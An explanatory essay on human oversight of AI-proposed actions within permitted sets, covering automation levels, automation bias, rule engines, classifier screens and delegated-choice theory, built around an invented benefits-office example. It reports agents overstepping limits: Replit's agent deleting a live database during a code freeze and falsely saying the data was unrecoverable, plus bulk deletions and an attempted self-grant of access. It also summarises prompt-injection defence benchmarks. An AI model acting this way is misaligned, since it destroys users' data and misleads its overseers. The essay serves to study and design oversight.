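# Human oversight of AI-proposed options within bounded decision spaces

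## How an AI proposes and a person decides

In human oversight of AI proposals, an AI system suggests what to do in a particular case, such as a customer refund, a change to a file or a debt, and a person decides whether it happens. The arrangement has four parts. The proposer is the AI system that generates the options. The permitted set, also called the bounded decision space, contains the actions that the AI may propose and the organisation may carry out in a given situation; software blocks all others. The reviewer is the person who approves, changes, rejects or escalates a proposal, where escalating means passing the decision to someone with more authority, time or knowledge. The decision record is the chain of log entries for one decision, covering the inputs, proposal, review, action and result.

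All this matters more now that the output of an AI system can trigger actions as well as inform people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews systems in which a model's output sets off a database query, edits a code repository or moves a laboratory instrument. In these systems, the model proposes, the software around it (the "harness") mediates, and the environment changes. A bad payment instruction can do damage without anybody having read it, whereas a bad answer on a screen does damage only if somebody acts on it.

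### One decision from start to finish

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a public benefits office has overpaid some people and has to recover the money. Its AI reads each file and proposes one of four actions: waive the debt, agree instalments, deduct the money from future payments, or refer the person for fraud investigation. The office handles 2,000 proposals a month, not counting those the limits block. Of these, 40 (2%) are harmful and 1,960 are sound. A harmful proposal might be a deduction that leaves a family short of food money, or a fraud referral for a man who reported his new job on time.

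In one file, a claimant owes 900 euros because the office was late in entering her pay rise, and the AI proposes to deduct 150 euros a month for six months (all sums in her case are invented). *Right-to-Act* (2026), which sets out a protocol for checking decisions before a system executes them, writes a proposal as a = (x, c, t, s, τ), where x is the operation, c the context, t the target, s the scope and τ the timing. Here the operation is a deduction, the target is the claimant's account, the scope is 150 euros a month, and the timing is the next six payments. The context is whatever the file shows about her. The office allows deductions in general, so whether it allows this one depends on the other fields.

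The limits then work as yes-or-no tests. Each test C₁, C₂, … Cₙ gives 1 if the proposal meets a condition and 0 if it does not. The permitted set contains only the proposals that score 1 on every test, so strong evidence that the debt exists cannot make up for a deduction that is too large. In an invented example, the office caps deductions at 100 euros a month. The 150-euro proposal fails, and the software returns it with the reason. The AI then proposes 75 euros a month for twelve months, which passes.

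*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with executable rules, calls this exchange "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". Rules admit a proposal, refuse it with a reason, or narrow what the model may propose. A refusal goes back to the model, which tries again, up to a fixed number of steps. A separate program, the host, carries out only what the rules have admitted, so the language model never touches the payment system directly. The evidence for the pattern is thin because Handschuh and colleagues report only one demonstration run and no measurement that isolates the pattern's effect. They also concede that the pattern limits what can happen but does not establish whether an admitted proposal is the best one.

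The reviewer is there because a deduction of 75 euros a month satisfies every rule the benefits office has but may still be wrong for this claimant. For such cases, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design in which the check before each action can approve the action, refuse it, or, if it is lawful but consequential, route it to a person. In the claimant's file, the reviewer finds a note of a phone call in which she said she was behind with her rent. He changes the deduction to instalments of 45 euros over twenty months (invented). This is an override, a decision that departs from what the AI proposed. The software checks his version against the same limits and then sets up the plan.

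The system must record a decision before acting on it. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that controls what AI agents may execute, allows no side effect unless a decision record permitting it already exists. Each record also identifies the version of the policy in force, so that somebody can later rerun the check exactly as it stood. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) adds human approvals, overrides and corrections to the same journal as the inputs and the resulting actions. For this claimant, the journal would show the refused 150 euros, the admitted 75, the reviewer's 45 and his reason for it. It should also show, months later, whether she kept up the payments, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the override was a good one.

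### Who limits whom

Researchers use "bounded decision space" to mean either limits that people set for an AI, as in the benefits office, or limits that an AI sets for a person, as in another line of research. It is easy to misread a result about one as applying to the other.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of an AI limiting a person's choices. Its system scores every available action and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The person may take only an action whose score is within a margin ε of the highest. The system also adds a small random boost to the scores below the top, which makes it easier to search for a good value of ε. The person can choose any action when ε is 1, but only the highest-scoring action when ε is 0 and there is very little randomness.

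In the study, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about stopping a forest fire on a ten-by-ten grid. At each step the player picked a burning tile to extinguish, and the system greyed out the tiles it did not allow. With choices restricted this way and ε near 0.1, players did about 30% better than players without help. They also did 2.3% better than the AI playing alone, which itself easily beat unaided people. According to the paper, these results come from a single toy game, and use in high-stakes fields would need further work on safety and fairness.

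For tasks in which an expert picks a label for each case, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives a reason not to let experts choose outside the AI's list, which is that good results would then depend on their knowing when to do so. The paper cites a large experiment in which they mostly did not know. Experts who could leave the list gave a wrong label when the list contained the right one more often than they found the right label when the list lacked it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) also reports, from a large study with human subjects, that limiting experts' choice improved performance.

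There is a decent case for narrowing a person's choices when the aim is a better average score, but it does not carry over to oversight. The reviewer in the benefits office is there to correct the AI's mistakes, and he cannot do that when the list omits the right answer and he may only choose from the list. This is a worry even in the model that Straitouri and colleagues use, because the person sees the full situation while the AI sees a representation that may have lost some of it. One of their examples of what may be lost is what a doctor learns by talking to patients. The phone call about the rent is another example.

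In practice, both kinds of limit affect the menu, the options the reviewer actually sees, which is usually a small part of the permitted set. Suppose the AI shows only two choices, a deduction and a fraud referral. The office's rules also allow a waiver or instalments, but a reviewer who can only choose from the screen can't select either, though perhaps nobody planned it that way. The office can keep the short menu for speed and also give him a way to reach all four actions. The experiments on labels suggest that he will sometimes choose an unlisted action when a listed one would have been better. That risk is acceptable for oversight, because otherwise he cannot correct the AI's omissions at all.

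### Ten levels of automation

How wide to set the limits and how much part the reviewer takes in the decision are separate choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an AI agent's agency, its capacity to carry out intended actions, from its autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it run without the user. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has much agency and little autonomy. In the benefits office, a manager can reduce the agent's agency by narrowing the permitted set, or its autonomy by tightening the review, without changing the other.

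The best-known scale for the reviewer's part comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The usual short wording comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases that wording and adds what each level would mean for a deduction in the invented office.

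| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An officer reads the file and works out what to do |
| 2 | Offers the full set of alternatives | The screen lists all four actions |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists two |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen suggests a deduction, and the officer acts on it or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The deduction starts when the officer clicks "approve" |
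| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The deduction starts on Friday unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The deduction starts and the officer gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer learns of it by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | The officer gets a notice only when the software selects the case |
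| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The deduction starts and the officer has no part in it |

An AI that offers a menu of options is at level 2 if the reviewer sees the whole permitted set, and at level 3 if the reviewer sees only part of it. At level 4 the AI suggests a single option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the reviewer approves. At level 6 it acts unless the reviewer vetoes the option within a set time, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards.

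The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most to a reviewer, though it looks small in the table, because it changes what happens when he does nothing. If he falls behind at level 5, a queue builds up and claimants wait, whereas at level 6 the deductions go ahead and the log records decisions that no person made.

All these forms occur in working systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to 36 papers on software in which a person and an algorithm analyse data together. In 20 of them, the software offers a few options. The review also found a system that gives the user some time to accept or decline a suggestion, and one that acts and then informs the user. It found that modules within a single system can run at different levels, with one offering several options and another offering one.

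An office that reviews only some proposals can also sit at more than one level. If it sends fraud referrals to a reviewer and lets waivers through with a notice, it is at level 5 of the 1978 scale for the referrals and level 7 for the waivers, so no single level describes the whole system. Feng and colleagues propose five levels based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them and describes the approver as someone whom the agent involves only when it needs approval in specified risky situations, which fits this office well. Early critics complained that the ten levels of the 1978 scale gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replies in the later book that the original report never meant them to. The levels describe who may act and when, but not whether the person at level 5 does any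 good.

### Why a reviewer's presence is not enough

At level 5, the reviewer can stop all 40 harmful proposals (an invented figure). He may not stop them all, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with less checking than it needs.

The concern about reducing people to monitors of automated systems predates today's AI. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs whose holders had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that designers create such jobs by automating the work of operators they consider unreliable, then expect those operators to take over when conditions become abnormal. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) repeats the warning against turning active controllers into passive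 monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for what the system does.

People do correct some of what an AI proposes. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) looked at domain experts who labelled clinical texts with the help of automated suggestions. The experts corrected errors in the suggestions and on average found more of what they were looking for, but they also took less initiative. A reviewer with the same habits would fix a deduction that was too high but might never think of waiving the debt.

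The high share of sound proposals in the benefits office, 49 in every 50 (invented), makes things worse because a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time. He would become more convinced each week that checking finds nothing. All 40 harmful proposals would go through, as they would with no reviewer, and the record would show 2,000 human approvals.

This office would not meet the definition of human oversight that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They wrote it partly in response to laws that require such oversight, including the EU's AI Act. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the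 extent that it leads to a "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system, regardless of the approvals in the log. If the same harms happen with or without the reviewer, the oversight has had no effect, however long he spent on each file.

An evaluation of human review has to measure the severity of harmful proposals as well as their number. A reviewer who stops 20 of 40 harmful proposals (invented figures) halves their number, but most of the harm remains if the 20 he stops are instalment plans that are slightly too steep and the 20 he misses include every wrongful fraud referral. He can also add harm by refusing a sound waiver. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own, so the comparison has to include the harm he causes as well as the harm he prevents. An office can find out how often real reviewers catch bad proposals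 only by testing.

Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervening, and the case of the claimant with rent arrears illustrates them. To monitor the proposal, the reviewer needs access to the note of her phone call, which he lacks if it sits in another department's system. He also has to notice the note and understand that arrears plus a deduction could make her lose her flat. To intervene, he needs the authority, skill and willingness to change the proposal, and the change has to be feasible, which it no longer is if the payment run has started. Even when these conditions are met, pressure from management can undermine his review. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

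They speak of an illusion of human control when an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving that person the means to prevent it. Zhu and Cai similarly do not accept an available takeover button as proof of effective control. An "override" button on every screen in the benefits office does not make the claimant any safer if the reviewer has never seen the note about her rent.

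## Setting limits on what the AI may propose

A designer can write the limits for the benefits office starting with those that nobody there can change and ending with those that need a running count. The office's rules, figures and law are fictional.

### Seven kinds of limit

Legal prohibitions come first, because no manager can lift them. For example, if the law protects 800 euros a month of every claimant's income, the AI may not propose a deduction that takes anyone's income below that amount, however clear the debt is.

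The next limit is the authority of the person the AI acts for. If an officer may waive debts of up to 300 euros, the AI working for him should not be able to waive 900. Designers easily get this wrong, because the AI often runs under an account with far wider powers than the officer's. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a developer of such systems, points out that a sign-in shows who is asking but not what the agent may do for that person.

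Limits on scope determine which records and systems the AI can access. To handle an overpayment, it needs the claimant's file and the debt ledger. It may have to read her bank details, but it does not need to change them, so read and write access need separate limits. The most familiar limits are on amounts, such as the office's cap of 100 euros a month on any deduction.

Reversibility is harder to define in a rule. The office can refund a wrong deduction within days, though a refund will not undo an eviction. It can hardly take back a fraud referral once investigators have called the man's employer. So the AI may draft a referral, but the software will not send it until a person approves it. For deductions, the first payment must be scheduled at least 14 days ahead, which leaves time to cancel.

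Some conditions must be met before an action. The office must have sent the claimant a notice and given her 28 days to reply. Before a fraud referral, the AI must have searched the file for a report of the change, which would protect the man who reported his new job on time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which presents a system that turns written policies into executable rules, explains why the wording of such conditions matters. A prohibition blocks an action while some fact is true, so the action goes through if the fact is missing, whereas a precondition blocks the action until its fact is true, so a missing fact leads to a refusal. If the appeals database is down, "no deduction while an appeal is open" lets the deduction through, but "no deduction until the database confirms that no appeal is open" stops it.

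Cumulative limits apply to the total across several actions. After the software refuses a deduction of 150 euros a month, the AI could propose two plans of 75 euros for the same debt, each under the cap. The office therefore also limits a claimant's total deductions to 120 euros a month. It could also cap fraud referrals across the whole office, so that a fault in the AI cannot cause hundreds of referrals before anyone notices.

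### The permitted set as a formula

Write S for the situation when the AI makes a proposal: what the file shows, which officer it works for, the date, and what the office has already done about this claimant. The permitted set is

P(S) = { a : C₁(a, S) = 1, C₂(a, S) = 1, …, Cₙ(a, S) = 1 }

where each C is a yes-or-no test on an action a. A cumulative limit adds a budget. Let u(S) be what earlier actions have used up in the current period, k(a) what the new action would add, and B the ceiling. The action must also satisfy

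u(S) + k(a) ≤ B

for every budget the office keeps. The table applies this to the claimant who owes 900 euros, on the assumption that she has an income of 950 euros a month and no other deductions.

| Kind of limit | Test for a deduction of d euros a month over m months | 150 euros over 6 months | 75 euros over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 950 − d ≥ 800 | Pass | Pass |
| Authority | The officer may handle debts of this size | Pass | Pass |
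| Scope | The debt and the account belong to the open file | Pass | Pass |
| Amount | d ≤ 100 and d × m ≤ 900 | Fail | Pass |
| Reversibility | The first payment is at least 14 days away | Pass | Pass |
| Precondition | The office sent notice at least 28 days ago | Pass | Pass |
| Budget | Other deductions + d ≤ 120 | Fail | Pass |

If she were already repaying 60 euros a month on an older debt, the 75-euro plan would exceed the 120-euro budget, and the AI could propose at most 60. The budget also has to count plans that are still waiting for review. Otherwise two proposals in the reviewer's queue can each fit within the same unused 120 euros but together exceed it. The software should run the tests when the AI makes the proposal and again just before the payment system acts, since her income may have changed in between.

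Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a more general version, in which each rule returns a probability πⱼ that the proposed step would break it. The rule may take into account the agent's identity, its earlier steps, the proposed step and a shared record of what other agents have done. The chance of breaking at least one rule is then

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

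so two rules at 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.28. If every rule returns only 0 or 1, v is 0 exactly when the action passes all of them, and the result is the permitted set again. The multiplication is exact only if the rules fail independently, which is doubtful for several rules about the same payment. Kaptein and colleagues then set a budget for the expected number of violations across all of an organisation's agents. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The yes-or-no version suits the benefits office better, because an officer can tell a claimant who appeals which test decided her case.

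### "None of these" and "escalate"

Sometimes none of the four actions passes. A claimant living on exactly 800 euros cannot lawfully pay anything back, and her debt may be too large for the officer to waive. If the AI must still pick an action, it may pick the fraud referral because no test on amounts applies to it. The AI needs two more answers. "None of these" means that no action fits and the debt stays as it is for now. "Escalate" would send this file to a manager with authority to waive the debt. The reviewer needs both answers too, or he will approve the less bad of two bad proposals and the record will show that he agreed to it.

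Both answers must pass every test and count against no budget. A monthly cap on escalations, for example, would leave the AI stuck once the office reached it. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in rules that a language model had extracted from a shop's customer-service policy. The model turned an instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two lookup tools used to authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past the rule.

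Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a milder case in *Sapien*, a Google system for limiting agents. Some agents kept trying to use a tool they didn't have until they hit a limit of 200 attempts.

### Enforcing the limits outside the model

As Kaptein and colleagues write, putting limits in a model's instructions makes bad actions less likely but does not block one the model proposes anyway. The software around the model has to enforce the limits.

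The simplest way to enforce limits is a closed list of actions. If the office gives the AI no function for changing bank details, the AI can't change them. But the list checks only the name of the action, so it allows a deduction of 5,000 euros as readily as one of 50. A single broad function can also make the list ineffective. A function that takes an account, an amount and a number of months has a predictable effect, but one that runs any code the model writes could do almost anything. For this reason, Tiffany and colleagues removed a general tool for running Python from all the agents in their longer test.

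Action masking rules out forbidden actions before the model chooses. The software works out which actions the situation permits, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a deduction 60%, a fraud referral 30% and a waiver 10% (invented figures). If the referral fails its precondition, the deduction rises to 86% and the waiver to 14%. Masking suits short menus better than free text, such as a letter to the claimant, because the software must identify the forbidden choices in advance. It can also hide that the model gave the referral a 30% probability, whereas a refused proposal can leave a log entry.

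A rule engine checks each call, including its amounts and targets, after the model proposes it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The engine collects the rules for the function being called and checks the prohibitions first, then the permissions. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. It can then return the reason to the model, ask a person or end the run. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers a check of whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, the system asks the user. The benefits office could write a similar rule to send a reviewer every deduction for a claimant with rent arrears.

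But a rule engine can check only facts that reach it in a usable form. If the arrears appear only in a note of a phone call, the rule never fires. The source of a fact matters too. Yu and colleagues accept facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, so the model cannot satisfy a rule by writing that the claimant has agreed.

In Progent, a language model writes rules for what is permitted in each task and revises them as the work goes on. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules permit nothing that the old ones didn't, the change takes effect at once. Any change that permits something new needs approval from a person or, less safely, from an automatic setting. In one test, only 6% of the updates needed this approval, so a person could review them all.

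A single-action permission lets the AI do only what the person approved. In Biometric Update's hypothetical case, an employee asks an AI assistant for access to a dashboard. The system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. It accepts one matching submission, and the permission expires if unused. In the benefits office, approval of 45 euros over twenty months would permit only that plan on that account.

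Yu and colleagues require fresh approval for each retry after a fault, while the system in the dashboard case recognises an identical retry and returns the original tracking number. The second approach saves the reviewer some clicks, provided the payment system can recognise a duplicate. A single-use permission does not prove that a person approved the action if the agent can press the "approve" button itself, and it does not show whether the person was right to approve.

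### A second model as a screen

A second AI model can judge questions that no fixed rule covers, such as whether an action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such model. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks its user by default before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, software makes these decisions instead. It allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block it.

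The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and tends to block. If it flags an action, the same model reasons step by step before deciding whether to block it. The agent receives the reason for a block and may try something safer. After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, which might bias the classifier toward approval, and the text of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, when an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. The problem would be worse in the benefits office, where the classifier would judge a fraud referral without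 seeing the evidence for it, because the claimant's file is text that the agent has read and would be removed.

In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier let some dangerous actions through, mostly because it treated the user's consent as broader than it was. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. A second model makes more sense as an addition to fixed rules, where it can block more actions but can't permit any that the rules forbid.

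### How well rule engines work in tests

Most of the published tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks that include such attacks. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these runs, all changes that widened the rules were approved automatically. When a person reviewed the rules and each of these changes, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

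Yu and colleagues later ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different, smaller model. Successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the agent completed only 62.5% of legitimate tasks, against 79.2% without any defence. Their own system, NOMOS, stopped every attack and completed 70.8%. Yu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and with only 16 tasks, the gap between the two systems on legitimate tasks could be chance. They traced several of Progent's failures to requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which do not name the payee, so rules derived from the request could not specify the account. NOMOS derives its rules from the bank's written policy, which allows payments only to payees the user has named or paid before.

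Ordinary proposals that are wrong for the claimant are a bigger risk to the benefits office than attackers are. Yu and colleagues studied a situation closer to this one, counting how often an agent broke the company's written policy in simulated airline and retail customer service with no attacker involved. Among calls that changed something, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as before. Wang and colleagues report that hand-written rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs and every hazardous action by a household robot agent.

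These effects are large, and I see no good reason for an office to rely on instructions alone. But the tests cover only violations that somebody could write down as a rule. Shi and colleagues say their system does not defend against harm done with permissions the task needs. Such harm includes a deduction that is lawful and under the cap but wrong for this claimant.

### How limits fail

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told it not to change code without permission, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SFist (2025) reports that a code freeze was also in force and that the agent had been told to show every proposed change before making it. On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted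 a live company database, according to Tom's Hardware.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, reports the loss of 1,206 records of executives and says the agent also made up about 4,000 users. The agent falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. Much of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots.

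The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent could still write to the live database. This is enough to explain the deletion without relying on the agent's statement, shown in the screenshots, that it "panicked". If the freeze had removed the agent's write access, the deletion would have failed whatever text the model produced. Huang describes a similar case at Meta, where a researcher told an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. The agent's memory system lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

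An AI with broader permissions than its task requires can cause harm without breaking any rule. Huang reports secondhand that an Amazon coding tool chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but nobody had decided that it should be able to delete the environment.

The developer in Biometric Update describes an assistant built to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. The attempt would have worked under a shared administrator account, and the log would have shown only the account's name. Anthropic guards against the same problem by dropping users' blanket permissions, such as unrestricted shell access, when auto mode starts. Those permissions would otherwise let the most damaging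 commands bypass the classifier.

Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and later sends an email outside the company. Each step is permitted, and neither alone reveals the leak. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules in the operating system, and notes that many policies concern the order of events or the flow of data, which checks on single calls miss.

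A budget catches the two 75-euro plans in the benefits office, but it can't catch sequences that don't involve a sum. Suppose the AI misreads a letter on Monday and lowers the claimant's recorded rent. On Tuesday it proposes a higher deduction because her rent is low. Both steps pass, and the reviewer, who sees only Tuesday's, finds that the figures agree. The office needs a rule that a person must check any figure the AI has changed before a deduction can be based on it. The software can enforce this rule by marking changed figures. Kaptein and colleagues suggest this approach in general, keeping a few running values instead of the whole history.

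Tiffany and colleagues built Sapien to write rules about sequences of actions. When a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week, a closed list has to allow payments to anyone for any amount. A Sapien rule requires the agent to read the transactions first, then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed in them. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked which attacks the rules would still permit. On long tasks, where the attacks used tools the task itself needed, Sapien blocked 64.6% of them, while a closed list blocked 32.4%. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a report, which fixed rules cannot judge.

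### The cost of limits that are too tight

Tight limits also block legitimate work. In the household tests by Wang and colleagues, the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a small loss compared with the benefit of ending the hazardous actions. The loss was far larger in one of Yu and colleagues' tests, on workplace messaging. Repairing a single rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. How wide the limits should be depends on how much harm comes from allowing a bad action and from blocking a good one.

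Many refusals come from badly written rules. Wang and colleagues had a language model write some of their rules, and it turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Tiffany and colleagues found a rule that required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". Yu and colleagues discarded or repaired 29 of 79 draft rules for the airline because they could not work as written.

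Such checks on form miss rules that run without error but do the opposite of what the policy says. A telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the draft rule forbade requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over old transcripts, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well. The benefits office can do the same with last year's decisions before it switches on a new rule. A high refusal rate is a reason to review the rule, but it does not prove the rule wrong, since some of those decisions may have been bad.

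*ToolGuardian* (2026), another rule system, warns that a missing exception can still produce a wrong decision. A rule repeats its mistake on every file it covers, whereas a person who misjudges one file may get the next one right. For example, the 100-euro cap will block a claimant who wants to repay 120 euros a month to clear her debt before she moves abroad. It will also block everyone else who asks to pay faster, until somebody escalates the case and the office rewrites the rule.

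## How wide the limits should be

The benefits office's 100-euro cap blocks a claimant who wants to repay faster, but a higher cap would allow deductions that other claimants cannot afford. Economists study this trade-off as "delegated choice". A principal (the office) announces which options it will accept, and an agent (the AI) finds out which options are available in a case and proposes one. The two rank the options differently, and the principal can only accept or refuse, because it has no way to pay the agent for choosing well. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces the theory to the economist Bengt Holmström, who showed that an agent should get more freedom the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

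The theory applies even if an AI does not want anything. Its "preference" is the ranking that determines which option it proposes. Suppose the supplier trained the office's AI to recover money quickly. The AI will then rank a steep deduction above a gentle instalment plan, even where the office would choose the plan.

### Why a good rule forbids some good options

Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study a principal who can check the option an agent proposes but does not know what else the agent could have proposed. The working version, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), starts from company mergers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm can choose between two mergers. Merger A adds 10 million euros to profits and costs consumers 2 million. Merger B adds 6 million to profits and gives consumers 5 million. The regulator wants the largest total gain. If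 it allows every merger with a positive total, the firm proposes A, for a total of 8 million. If it allows only mergers that do not hurt consumers, the firm has to propose B, for a total of 11 million.

The stricter rule does better by the regulator's own standard, even though it forbids a merger that the regulator would have welcomed. When A is the only merger available, however, the regulator loses its 8 million. Similarly, a cap of 50 euros a month in the benefits office would move the AI from a 75-euro deduction to 45-euro instalments where both are possible, but it would leave a claimant with no plan if 75 euros is the only workable one.

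In the general model, each option has a value u to the agent and a value v to the principal alone. The principal's payoff is v + αu, where α is the weight it gives to the agent's interests. The office has no reason to value its AI's ranking in itself, so α is 0. Armstrong and Vickers show that the best rule then permits an option only if v ≥ r(u), where the threshold r rises with u, so the options the agent likes most must meet the highest threshold.

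If the principal permits every option that has positive value to them, tightening the rule slightly excludes only options worth almost nothing to them. An agent that would have chosen one of those options will sometimes choose another permitted one instead, which on average is worth much more to the principal.

In one of their examples, v is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, u anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent has μ options on average. The best threshold is

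r(u) = μu / (4 + μu)

For an option at the top of the agent's ranking (u = 1), the threshold is 0.33 when the agent has two options on average and 0.71 when it has ten. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that suits the principal, so the principal can be stricter. This matters for AI systems, which can often draft fifty repayment plans almost as easily as five.

Armstrong and Vickers also find a reason for leniency. If the agent has to search for options at its own expense, the principal may accept some that are bad for the principal, because otherwise the agent would search less. This reason is weaker for an AI, since the office pays for the computing and can decide how much the AI searches.

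### A guarantee of at least half

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, study how much a principal loses by delegating a search. In their main model, the agent draws n options independently from the same distribution and proposes one. The principal accepts the proposal only if its value to the principal meets a threshold. They prove that some threshold gives the principal at least half the expected value it would get by seeing all n options and choosing its favourite, however different the agent's preferences are. The principal does not need to know what the agent prefers.

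The proof uses a prophet inequality, an older result about gambling. A gambler sees n prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. A prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. A gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable fixed threshold can expect at least half of what the prophet gets.

Delegation matches this game if the options are lined up from the agent's most preferred to its least. The agent proposes the first option that clears the principal's threshold, just as the gambler takes the first prize that clears his. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020) note in *Delegated Stochastic Probing* that the gambler's guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows every prize arranges their order. So even an agent whose ranking is the worst possible for the principal cannot push the principal below the guaranteed half.

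The argument for one half is short. Leaving ties aside, choose t so that the best of the n options exceeds it exactly half the time. Let Eᵢ be the average amount by which option i exceeds t, counting zero when it falls short. Then

expected value of the best option ≤ t + E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

expected value of the accepted option ≥ ½t + ½(E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

The ½t term comes from the fact that some option qualifies half the time, and any qualifying option is worth at least t. The agent must also propose option i whenever it is the only one that qualifies. The other options all fall short at least half the time, so the principal receives at least half of each Eᵢ.

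No rule can guarantee the principal more than half of what they would get if they saw every option. Suppose the agent nearly always has an option worth 1 to the principal, and once in a hundred cases also has one worth 100, which the agent likes less. A principal who saw every option would average about 2. With a low threshold, the agent always proposes the option worth 1, so the principal averages about 1. With a high threshold, the principal gets 100 once in a hundred cases and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1.

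The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, when the two sides' values are independent and vary continuously. If the principal can also see how much the agent values the proposal, it can set a higher bar for proposals the agent values highly, and the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of options, n, grows. That formula includes a factor of 1 − 6/n, so it gives no guarantee with six options or fewer. Still, an office that can read its AI's internal scores has information that a merger regulator lacks.

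### A worked example

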